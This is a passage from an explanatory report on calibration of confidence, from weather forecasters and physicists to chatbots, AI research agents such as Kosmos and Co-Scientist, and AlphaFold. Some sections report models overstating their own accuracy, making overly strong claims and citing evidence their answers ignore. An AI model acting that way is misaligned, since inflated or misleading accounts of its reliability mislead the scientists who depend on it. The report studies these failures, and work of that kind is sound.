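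American forecasters later gave probabilities instead. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviews their record, including a year of US Weather Bureau forecasts of rain and snow that began in April 1967. For the period just after each forecast, the stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points across more than 16,800 forecasts. The average difference was 5 points for the most distant period. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) also concludes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature.

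Eight forecasters in Salt Lake City were less well calibrated. The probabilities of rain they gave in 1,095 predictions from around 1951 were mostly too high. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the forecasters were hedging, because the public forgives a false forecast of rain more readily than a failure to predict it.

Murphy credited the Weather Bureau's success to years of experience with probabilities and to the forecasts being part of real daily work rather than an experiment. It also helps that a forecaster answers nearly the same question every day and learns the answer a day later, so someone who often says 30% soon has hundreds of cases to check.

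Small experiments support the idea that feedback improves calibration. In one from 1958, 14 people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and saw their own calibration curves after each of five sessions. Their calibration error fell by an average of 48%, while it rose by 36% among six people who didn't get this feedback. In another, from 1962, students guessed from personality tests whether patients were in hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. Coaching on calibration lowered their average confidence from 78% to 74%, closer to their accuracy, which stayed at 68%.

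Political experts forecast rare events, such as the fall of a government, where no two cases are much alike, and they may wait years to learn whether they were right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over roughly two decades and scored them with Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas were better calibrated than those who reasoned from one big theory.

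Scientists differ in how often they find out whether their predictions were right. Researchers who screen hundreds of compounds a week get feedback much like a weather forecaster's, while someone who plans clinical trials may see only a few results in a decade.

### Physicists' error bars

Physicists state their confidence whenever they publish a measurement with an error bar. In "10.0 ± 0.3", the 0.3 is usually a standard uncertainty. If errors follow a bell curve, the true value will be within one standard uncertainty of the measured value about 68% of the time and within two about 95%.

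Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants of physics. They found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small, and likened this to the overconfidence that psychologists find in other judgments. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, extended the test to 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in several sciences. The true values are often unknown, so Bailey compared measurements of the same quantity with each other:

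$$z = \frac{|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2}}.$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the measured values and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their standard uncertainties. For measurements of 10.0 ± 0.3 and 11.0 ± 0.4, the difference is 1.0 and the combined uncertainty is 0.5, so $z$ is 2. Only about 5% of pairs should differ by more than twice their combined uncertainty.

| Measurements | Differ by more than 2 combined uncertainties | Differ by more than 5 |
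|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Medical researchers did about as well as physicists. The last row covers studies in which many laboratories measured the same thing without knowing what the others had found. These studies had the least reliable error bars, perhaps because the laboratories had no known answer to compare with their results and so were less likely to recheck an odd one.

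Multiplying every error bar for the physical constants by about 3.7 would reduce the miss rate of the 95% intervals to the expected 5%. But it would also make most of the bars far too wide, because a minority of very large misses causes much of the miscalibration. A single correction therefore works less well for the constants than it did for the leading models' probabilities on EDB-Bio.

Youden's *Systematic errors in physical constants* explains how error bars come to be too small. Laboratories often estimate their error from the scatter of repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions, but a fault in the apparatus shifts all the observations together and adds no scatter. Bailey gives the example of a particle collider near Geneva, where for the first five years nobody realized that current leaking from a local railway was disturbing the magnets and affecting measurements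 of the Z boson's mass. Agreement among a model's repeated answers has the same weakness as a measure of confidence, because a systematic error in the model will appear in every answer.

People do even worse with quantities they haven't measured. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time but typically missed it 20% to 50% of the time. GPT-5.2's 95% intervals for population statistics missed 80% of the time. That looks worse, but the questions were different.

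### Hard questions, easy questions and apparent overconfidence

Psychologists have found that people look overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff saw it in 16 sets of results from questions with two possible answers. Average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.91, so people did adjust their confidence to how hard a set was, but not enough.

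Expertise in a subject doesn't seem to improve calibration, except by making the questions easier. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on each set and were equally well calibrated on both.

Researchers disagree about what causes the effect. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) argues that most of it comes from how researchers choose questions and calculate the results, not from a flaw in people's thinking.

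They argue that the choice of questions can make people look overconfident, which is similar to the problem with Humanity's Last Exam. Quiz writers tend to pick surprising facts, so sensible guesses are wrong more often than usual. Researchers can avoid this by asking about randomly chosen members of a defined class, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 people. Juslin and colleagues compared 35 random question sets with 95 other sets from earlier studies. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds, but accuracy was 72% on the random sets and 64% on the others, so overconfidence was 1 and 9 percentage points respectively.

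Critics could reply that the random sets were easier, so the hard-easy effect alone would predict less overconfidence on them. Juslin and colleagues then compared hard sets of both kinds on which people had the same average score, 65%. Overconfidence was still 10 points for the ordinary sets and 5 for the random ones. The choice of questions accounted for about half of the overconfidence in that comparison, leaving the rest unexplained.

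Some of the rest could come from the confidence scale itself. With two possible answers, the lowest sensible confidence is 50% and the highest is 100%. Someone who is guessing and uses the scale a little carelessly can only err upward, which looks like overconfidence, while someone who is certain can only err downward, which looks like underconfidence. Hard tests produce more upward errors, and easy tests produce more downward ones.

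Luck adds to this because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so chance changes in measured accuracy also change measured overconfidence. Suppose two groups both have 75% confidence and would be right 75% of the time in the long run. If one happens to score 80% and the other 70%, the first will seem to have taken an easy test and been 5 points underconfident, and the second to have taken a hard test and been 5 points overconfident.

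In the random sets from their own laboratory, Juslin and colleagues found that apparent overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After they corrected for the scale and luck, it fell by only 2.0 points, with a margin of error of 2.7, so the remaining effect could be zero. *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) uses a mathematical argument to conclude that all types of judges will show this hard-easy effect in almost all cases, so we can learn little from it about how a particular judge thinks.

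These arguments are convincing for two-choice quizzes, but they don't rule out overconfidence among experts in general. Physicists make their error bars too short, and the end of a scale can't explain this because error bars have no maximum length.

The same caution applies to models. GPT-4o's calibration error is much larger on Humanity's Last Exam than on medical questions, but nearly any forecaster would probably show a difference in the same direction. A model that answers more questions correctly than the people it is compared with will also tend to look less overconfident for that reason alone.

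### Scientists forecasting replications and experiments

Replication projects repeat published experiments to see whether the results hold, which gives scientists a definite outcome to forecast. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Anna Dreber and colleagues had psychologists trade contracts that paid out only if a given study replicated. The contract's price can serve as the group's probability that the study will replicate. Of 41 studies, 16 (39%) replicated, while the average final price implied 55%. The traders as a group were too optimistic by 16 percentage points, about twice the gap that chance would typically produce with so few studies. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the market correctly predicted 71% of the outcomes, compared with 58% for a survey of the same people before trading.

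Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) ran a similar exercise on 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The average market price implied that 63% would replicate, and 62% did. The match was partly luck, since the replication rate in a sample of only 21 studies can easily be off by 10 points. The correlation of about 0.84 between prices and outcomes is more impressive, because it shows that the scientists could tell the sounder studies from the weaker ones.

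Cancer researchers did far worse. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked them about the first replications from a large project in cancer biology. On average, they gave a replication a 75% chance of finding a statistically significant effect again. None of the five replications with results found one. If each had a 75% chance and the outcomes were independent, all five would fail about once in a thousand times. Researchers with more citations were more accurate, but those who knew most about the topic were less accurate.

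These three studies collected probabilities, so they can test whether the average forecast was too high or too low, but they are too small to show whether, for example, forecasts of 80% came true 80% of the time. The experts' errors went in the opposite direction from those of the leading models on EDB-Bio, which gave true hypotheses too low a probability. In both cases, though, much of the error could come from misjudging the base rate.

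Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope instead measured how accurately experts predict the size of a result. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), 208 academic experts forecast how online workers would score on a typing task under 15 incentives. Workers earned points by pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes, and typically scored around 2,000. An individual expert's forecast missed a group's average score by about 169 points. The average of the experts' forecasts missed by about 94 points and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Academic rank and citations did not predict accuracy, but confidence did to some extent. Non-experts' forecasts missed by more, but they ranked the incentives by effectiveness about as well as the experts did.

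Experts have also answered some of the questions that researchers gave to models. On BrainBench, neuroscientists were right more often when they were more confident. On SciPredict, experts were much better than models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they gave. Both results concern only discrimination.

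### Five direct comparisons of people and chatbots

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people and chatbots on five tasks, with the same questions and the same confidence scale for both. The people were American members of an online survey panel, not experts. The tasks were:

- choosing the winners of American football games, on which ChatGPT and Google's Bard competed with 502 people
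- choosing the winners in nine Oscar categories
- naming the objects in 20 quick sketches
- answering 22 trivia questions, each about whether a figure was above or below a given value
- answering 30 questions about an unnamed university, using data that were not online.

Everyone rated their confidence in each answer. At the end, before learning the results, they also estimated how many they had got right. The table shows the estimated score minus the actual score, in percentage points, so a positive figure means overconfidence.

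| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | −2 | +1 | +9 | n/a | n/a |
| Oscars | +7 | +7 | 0 | n/a | n/a |
| Sketches | +2 | +18 | +67 | n/a | n/a |
| Trivia | −8 | +15 | +30 | −5 | +2 |
| University | +4 | +22 | +12 | +3 | +11 |

Both people and chatbots were more often overconfident than underconfident, but people's average errors never exceeded 8 points. The most extreme case was Gemini on the sketches, where it named fewer than one out of 20 correctly but then estimated that it had named more than 14. Claude Sonnet was slightly underconfident on the trivia questions, and its estimate came closest to its actual score on the university questions.

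A group average can hide large individual errors, because the errors of overconfident and underconfident people cancel out. On the football games, the average person's estimate was off by 16 points, even though the group was off by only 2. ChatGPT's estimates were off by an average of 9 points a week. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss by about 10 points by chance in a typical week of about 15 games, so the data couldn't have shown any weakness smaller than that.

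The sketches were the only task on which both people and the two chatbots were good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.79 for people and 0.76 and 0.74 for the chatbots. On the football games, trivia and university questions, AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. The chatbots' clearest advantage was on the Oscars, where ChatGPT had an AUROC of 0.75 and people had 0.58.

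Those figures come from pooling everyone's answers, which puts people at a disadvantage because it mixes their different scales. One person may say 60% for a decent guess where another says 90%. A chatbot asked a hundred times is more like one person using one scale. When Cash and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each participant and averaged the results, the human figure rose from 0.52 to 0.62 on the football games and from 0.58 to 0.68 on the Oscars. The chatbots' slight advantage therefore depends on the method of calculation. They beat people in six of 14 comparisons and lost none when answers were pooled, but won four and lost four when each participant was scored separately.

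After the main round of the sketch task, people judged their own scores more accurately than they had beforehand, while ChatGPT and Gemini judged theirs less accurately. People's average error fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67 and Gemini's from 9.10 to 13.47. However, people did not improve on the trivia questions, and Claude Haiku improved on both tasks it attempted. Neither people nor chatbots received feedback during the main rounds, so they could learn only from how the task had gone. Cash and colleagues suggest that people notice when an answer comes slowly or feels uncertain, and that chatbots have no such experience.

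On the two tasks about future events, which are the most similar to predicting an experiment's result, the chatbots ranked their answers at least as well as people did by either calculation. Cash and colleagues call this pattern highly speculative, partly because they ran those tasks first, with different versions of the chatbots. The newest model in any of the five studies was Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025. The reported margins of error are probably too narrow, because repeated answers from one chatbot to the same 22 trivia questions carry far less information than the same number of independent answers.

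### Skilled forecasters and models on real events

The strongest human competitors are "superforecasters", whom Tetlock and colleagues identified by their results in large forecasting tournaments. Like weather forecasters, they make many predictions and see their scores. ForecastBench compares them with models on questions about future events, and new questions are added automatically. Nel notes that in its first results, in 2024, expert forecasters were well ahead of the best models.

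The gap later narrowed. In an October 2025 update, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute extrapolated the trend and estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin of error of more than a year. Much stronger models have come out since GPT-4.5, so the 2025 scores don't show who would forecast better today. Brier scores alone also don't show whether superforecasters or models were better calibrated.

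The adjustment for difficulty is necessary because scores from different questions can't be compared directly. Nel gives 0.15 to 0.20 as the usual range for superforecasters, and the best of the five models in that study, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.227. No superforecaster answered the study's 300 questions, so these scores don't show that the model was worse than the people. A forecaster who always said 40% would have scored 0.24 on those questions, and nobody knows how much better a skilled person would have done.

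### Individuals, averages and experts outside their field

Even on the same questions, a comparison between a model and experts can favor one side if it sets an individual's forecast against an average. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the average forecast beat nearly every expert who contributed to it, so a model that only matches the average of 200 experts is better than almost any single expert. A model whose answer is the average of many attempts should be compared with a group of people, or at least with one person who has thought about the question more than once.

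Averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated people can also make the group look underconfident. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50%, and two scientists have independent evidence that each raises it to 80%. Each scientist's evidence multiplies the odds by four, so together they justify odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average of their forecasts is still 80%. Comparing one model's probabilities with such an average would then make the model look bolder than the people.

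The choice of experts also matters. Many of the neuroscientists who took BrainBench judged work outside their specialty, whereas a laboratory would normally ask someone who knows the subject. Letting experts answer only questions in their field would be fairer, provided the model is tested on the same questions. Specialists might not do better, however, since the cancer researchers who knew the topic best were less accurate than the others.

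Even with the right people and questions, measuring one person's calibration takes many answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an imaginary forecaster who says 20% when the right figure is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. In their simulations, such a person had up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated on a test of 100 questions. A model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, but few scientists will answer even a hundred, so estimates of human calibration will usually be less certain than estimates of a model's.

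## What confidence is worth when deciding which predictions to act on

A laboratory picking the best few of many predictions only needs the model's confidence to rank them well. If it is deciding whether a single prediction is worth the cost of following up, it also needs to know how likely that prediction is to come true.

The invented model from the earlier example made 100 predictions. It was right on 30 of the 40 it stated at 90% confidence, 24 of the 40 at 70% and 10 of the 20 at 50%. A laboratory that follows up five of the 90% predictions can expect 3.75 of them to be right, compared with 3.2 for five chosen at random from all 100. The laboratory would make the same choice if the stated confidences had been 99%, 98% and 97%, so the miscalibration does not affect its decision here.

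Now suppose that following up a prediction costs 1 and that a right one returns 1.25. If the chance of success is $p$, the return is $R$ and the cost is $C$, the expected gain is

$$pR - C,$$

which is zero at $p = C/R$, or 80% in this case. At the stated 90%, each follow-up promises a gain of 0.9 × 1.25 − 1 = 0.125. At the true rate of 75%, it loses 0.0625. A laboratory that followed up all 40 would expect to gain 5 and would lose 2.5.

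Miscalibration causes a wrong decision only when the stated confidence and the true rate of correct predictions fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. If a correct prediction returned twice the cost of acting on it, the break-even point would be 50%, and a laboratory would be right to go ahead whether it put the chance of a correct prediction at 90% or 75%.

Ranking predictions by confidence also isn't enough when the experiments have different returns. Suppose two experiments each cost 1. The first tests a prediction stated at 90% confidence and returns 1.25 if it is correct, while the second tests one stated at 50% and returns 2 if it is correct. Using the stated confidence, the expected returns are 1.125 and 1.0, so the first looks better. If such predictions are actually correct 75% and 50% of the time, the expected returns are 0.94 and 1.0, so the second is better.

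### Where to set the cutoff

A laboratory that acts only on the most confident predictions makes fewer mistakes but passes over more predictions that would have come true. For the same 100 predictions, the table shows the total gain at three different returns:

| Predictions accepted | Number | Wrong | Right ones passed over | Gain if $R$ = 1.25 | Gain if $R$ = 1.5 | Gain if $R$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
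| 90% only | 40 | 10 | 34 | −2.5 | +5 | +20 |
| 70% and above | 80 | 26 | 10 | −12.5 | +1 | +28 |
| All | 100 | 36 | 0 | −20 | −4 | +28 |

The best cutoff depends on the return and on the success rate of the last predictions added, not on the average success rate. With a return of 1.5, the break-even success rate is 66.7%. The top 80 predictions succeed 67.5% of the time, so acting on all 80 makes a small profit. But the 40 predictions with a stated confidence of 70% succeed less often than the break-even rate and lose money, so the laboratory would do better with a cutoff of 90%.

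Calibration can't remove the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and keeping right ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of factual questions wrong. To bring wrong answers down to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its right answers. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, near the low end of the 0.70 to 0.85 range they found in published work on factual questions.

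The 5% appears to be a share of all the questions, including the discarded ones. If so, the model would give 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones out of 1,000 questions, so 12% of the answers it gave would be wrong. Keeping errors to 5% of the answers given is much harder. The last column below assumes that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, which comes close to reproducing the simulated figures.

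| AUROC | Right answers lost if errors are 5% of all questions | Right answers lost if errors are 5% of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | about 94% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | about 46% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | about 11% |

The leading commercial models had AUROCs of about 0.75 on the biological hypotheses in EDB-Bio, and the AUROC of stated confidence on factual questions is often below 0.60. At those levels, a laboratory can't get a nearly error-free list of predictions without discarding most of the correct ones. But many laboratories don't need such a list. If a successful drug candidate is worth fifty times the cost of a test, testing a list on which one prediction in ten is correct returns five times what the tests cost.

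### Why the top prediction often disappoints

If a model is perfectly calibrated, a laboratory that picks only the predictions made with 90% confidence can expect 90% of them to come true. The expected success rate of any group picked by confidence alone is the group's average confidence.

Random error in a model's stated confidence makes the top-ranked hypotheses look more likely than they are, even if the errors average out to zero. Suppose that 50 hypotheses have true chances of being correct spread around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the model's estimates of those chances have random errors of the same size. The highest of the 50 estimates will be about 82% on average, but that hypothesis will have only about a 66% chance of being correct. A hypothesis usually ranks first partly because its true chance is high and partly because the model overestimated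 it.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. In one example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will get 0.85 less than they expected, on average.

The same problem affects AI systems that try out changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement for the best of $K$ candidates as

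$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured values, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve. For the 50 hypotheses, these are 14.1 points, 0.5 and 2.25, which gives an overstatement of 16 points. The overstatement grows as the list gets longer, because $\kappa_K$ rises with $K$.

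Accepting only candidates that look good adds to the bias when most candidates are bad. Suppose a change makes a system worse by $e$, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of $e$. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and when it does, the measurement will be too high by 1.53$e$ on average.

The remedy is to pull every stated confidence toward the average before comparing them. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates how much of the spread reflects real differences rather than noise. In the example with 50 hypotheses, half of the spread is real, so a stated 82% becomes 66%. A correction fitted to past outcomes, such as Platt scaling, has a similar effect. The order stays the same if all the figures are equally noisy, but noisier figures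 move further, so an 82% can end up below a less noisy 75%.

Even when a model is calibrated, the predictions scientists choose to test can come true less often than its stated confidence if they also select on something else, such as surprise. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence, and 90 come true. Sixty of them are obvious, and 59 of those come true, while 31 of the 40 surprising ones do. A laboratory that drops the obvious predictions as not worth testing will have a success rate of about 78%, although the model was calibrated on the full set.

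### When the safest prediction is the least informative experiment

A laboratory that wants a working drug should favor predictions that are likely to come true. A laboratory that wants to learn something may prefer uncertain predictions, because it learns little from a result it can already foresee. Under the measure of expected information gain used in EDB-Bio, an experiment that settles a question yields 1 bit if two answers were equally likely, 0.47 bits if one answer had a 90% chance, and 0.08 bits if it had a 99% chance.

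An experiment whose outcome is a toss-up can be very informative, but it may not be useful if the question is trivial. Testing a confident prediction can be worthwhile when an important decision depends on it, such as whether to begin a clinical trial.

Luo and colleagues worry that scientists will drop studies when a model predicts against them. They accept that this will sometimes be sensible, but point out that such a study could lead to a breakthrough. They also note that scientists might see a result as merely incremental if a model had predicted it with high confidence.

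A study can be worth running even if a perfectly calibrated model gives its hypothesis a low probability. Suppose the model gives the hypothesis a 10% chance. If the study costs 1 and a positive result would be worth 20, the expected return is 2, so the study is worth running. The case for running it may be stronger if the model is miscalibrated. The leading models' probabilities on EDB-Bio were far too low, so a laboratory that dropped every hypothesis below 50% would have lost many true ones.

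A laboratory that always follows the model, and so never tests predictions rated below 50%, won't find out how often those predictions come true and can't correct the model's confidence figures for them. Testing a few of the rejected predictions, chosen at random, would provide the missing data.

### Adding a less accurate person to a team of models

Scientists can also combine a model's confidence with their own judgment. The method of Yáñez and colleagues does this for BrainBench's pairs of real and altered abstracts. For one person and one model, it estimates

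$$P(\text{first version is real}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_H x_H+\beta_M x_M)}}.$$

The size of $x_H$ is the person's confidence, and its sign is positive if the person chose the first version and negative if they chose the second. The model's $x_M$ is defined the same way. The method learns the weights $\beta$ from other items, so a team member whose confidence better predicts accuracy has more influence.

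When the two judgments are combined, a confident person can overrule an unsure model. In Luo and colleagues' regression, experts at the top of the confidence slider were right about 73% of the time, or odds of 2.7 to 1. Suppose the model gives the other version a 60% chance of being correct, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the two judgments rest on independent evidence, the combined odds are 2.7 / 1.5, or 1.8 to 1 in favor of the person's choice, a 64% chance that it is correct.

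Yáñez and colleagues tested all 15 combinations of one person and three Llama 2 chat models, from each member working alone to the full team of four. They used 503 expert judgments on the 100 pairs of abstracts that GPT-4 had helped to write. The experts were less accurate than the models on these pairs, but by a smaller margin than on the pairs written by people.

Adding a person improved all seven model-only teams, and a person paired with a model did better than two models. But when the researchers gave every judgment the same confidence, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams without one. The benefit therefore came partly from knowing when each member was sure and partly from having another opinion.

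Confidence didn't help in a second task, naming the objects in distorted photographs. Adding a person to one or two image classifiers again improved the results. But these mixed teams did just as well without the confidence figures, and pairs of classifiers did better without them. The classifiers gave high probabilities to most of their answers, so their confidence carried little information. A chat model that states 95% confidence in nearly every answer would have the same problem.

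The neuroscience result may overstate how much people would add to other teams. The three models come from one family and tend to make the same mistakes, so a second Llama adds less than a model from another developer might. Yáñez and colleagues also avoided the strongest models on BrainBench, because a much better teammate leaves little room for improvement. They measured the models' confidence by perplexity rather than by figures the models stated.

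### How people judge confidence from wording

Scientists often see only an answer and an explanation, without a confidence number, and must judge from the wording how far to trust the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 Americans, most without specialist knowledge, answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each person estimated the chance that each of 40 answers was right.

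People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information about the models' accuracy that the explanations did not convey. People also generally overestimated how accurate the answers were.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them pick out the right answers. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence giving the answer and the model's stated confidence, which is not a reliable difference.

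Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the token probability, so that low-probability answers came with uncertain language. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. People also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, but these were no more accurate. They could tell which of the model's answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to correct them. When they changed an answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

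A scientist who doubts a prediction can often do more than guess again, for instance by checking the literature or running a small pilot. In this study, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly judged the answers about as well as everyone else. Experts may still be better at spotting a weak explanation, but the study gives no strong reason to expect it. It would be safer to ask the model for its confidence as a number, check that number against past results, and give little weight to how assured the explanation sounds.

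### Confidence in AI research systems

Kosmos, Edison Scientific's research agent, writes reports that contain many separate claims. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) write in *Kosmos* that every statement in a report cites a paper or the code behind it. Readers can use the citation to check a claim, but it isn't a measure of how likely the claim is to be right.

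Expert scientists checked 102 statements from three reports and found that 79.4% held up. The rate depended on the type of statement:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The counts are inferred from the published percentages. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for interpretations could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that interpretations did worse because Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. The evaluators also noted that it makes "excessively strong claims".

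A reader could use these success rates as rough confidence levels, giving each statement the rate for its type. On the same 102 statements, this method would have an AUROC of about 0.64, higher than that of many models' stated confidence on factual questions. The reader would still have to do most of the checking. A typical discovery in a Kosmos report rests on 25 claims, and at the average success rate about five of them would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably find the wrong ones.

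An agent can also cite evidence that its answer doesn't depend on. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested other research agents by removing the evidence for a question in one run and reversing it in another. Claude agents answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but only 41% under a stricter test that also required the answer to change in response to both edits. If an agent would give the same answer without the data, the quality of the data is no reason to trust that answer more.

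Google's Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses instead. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which a model compares hypotheses two at a time, often through a simulated debate, and updates their Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard version of Elo, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning the next match. A hypothesis can win a debate and still be false, so this figure is not the probability that it will survive an experiment.

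The ratings contain some information about correctness. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the system difficult science questions with known answers, higher-rated answers were more often right, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. A separate part of the system that reviews each answer gave correctness scores with an AUROC of about 0.65. Neither test shows how well the system ranks new hypotheses. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives another reason to use such ratings only for ranking. When models judged matches between chatbots, the resulting Elo ratings often put the chatbots in nearly the same order as human judges did, but were off by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average.

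In laboratory tests of 11 treatments that Co-Scientist proposed, six worked. Three of five existing drugs inhibited leukemia cells, as did one of three in a harder test limited to drugs with no earlier evidence of working against the disease. Two of three treatments for liver fibrosis worked in miniature livers grown from human cells. But human experts had chosen which of the top-ranked proposals to test, so the success rate reflects their choices as well as the system's rankings. Nobody tested low-ranked proposals, so the results don't show whether higher-ranked proposals were more likely to work.

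### The precedent of AlphaFold

Biologists already routinely use confidence scores from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a protein a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the predicted local structure would match an experimental one. Scores above 90 count as very high confidence and scores below 50 as very low. Biologists often remove low-scoring regions before they use a structure. Very low scores are also useful because they often mark parts of a protein that have no fixed shape.

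The score works well because its developers trained it against known answers. They trained AlphaFold on more than 100,000 experimental structures, and part of the network learned to predict how accurate each region would be. In the 2021 *Nature* paper presenting the system, John Jumper and colleagues compared predicted and actual accuracy for about 10,800 protein chains that were not in the training data. The correlation was 0.76 and the slope of the fitted line was almost exactly 1, so the scores were good for ranking predictions and close to the right scale.

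A pLDDT of 90 is a predicted accuracy score for the local structure, not a 90% chance that the structure is right. Two parts of a protein can each score above 90 while their predicted position relative to each other is very uncertain. AlphaFold reports a separate estimate of that error. A single confidence figure for a whole hypothesis can also hide differences between its parts. A model may give a probability near 100% that a drug blocks an enzyme, but closer to 50% that blocking it will shrink a tumor. A laboratory would learn more from those two figures than from one combined figure.
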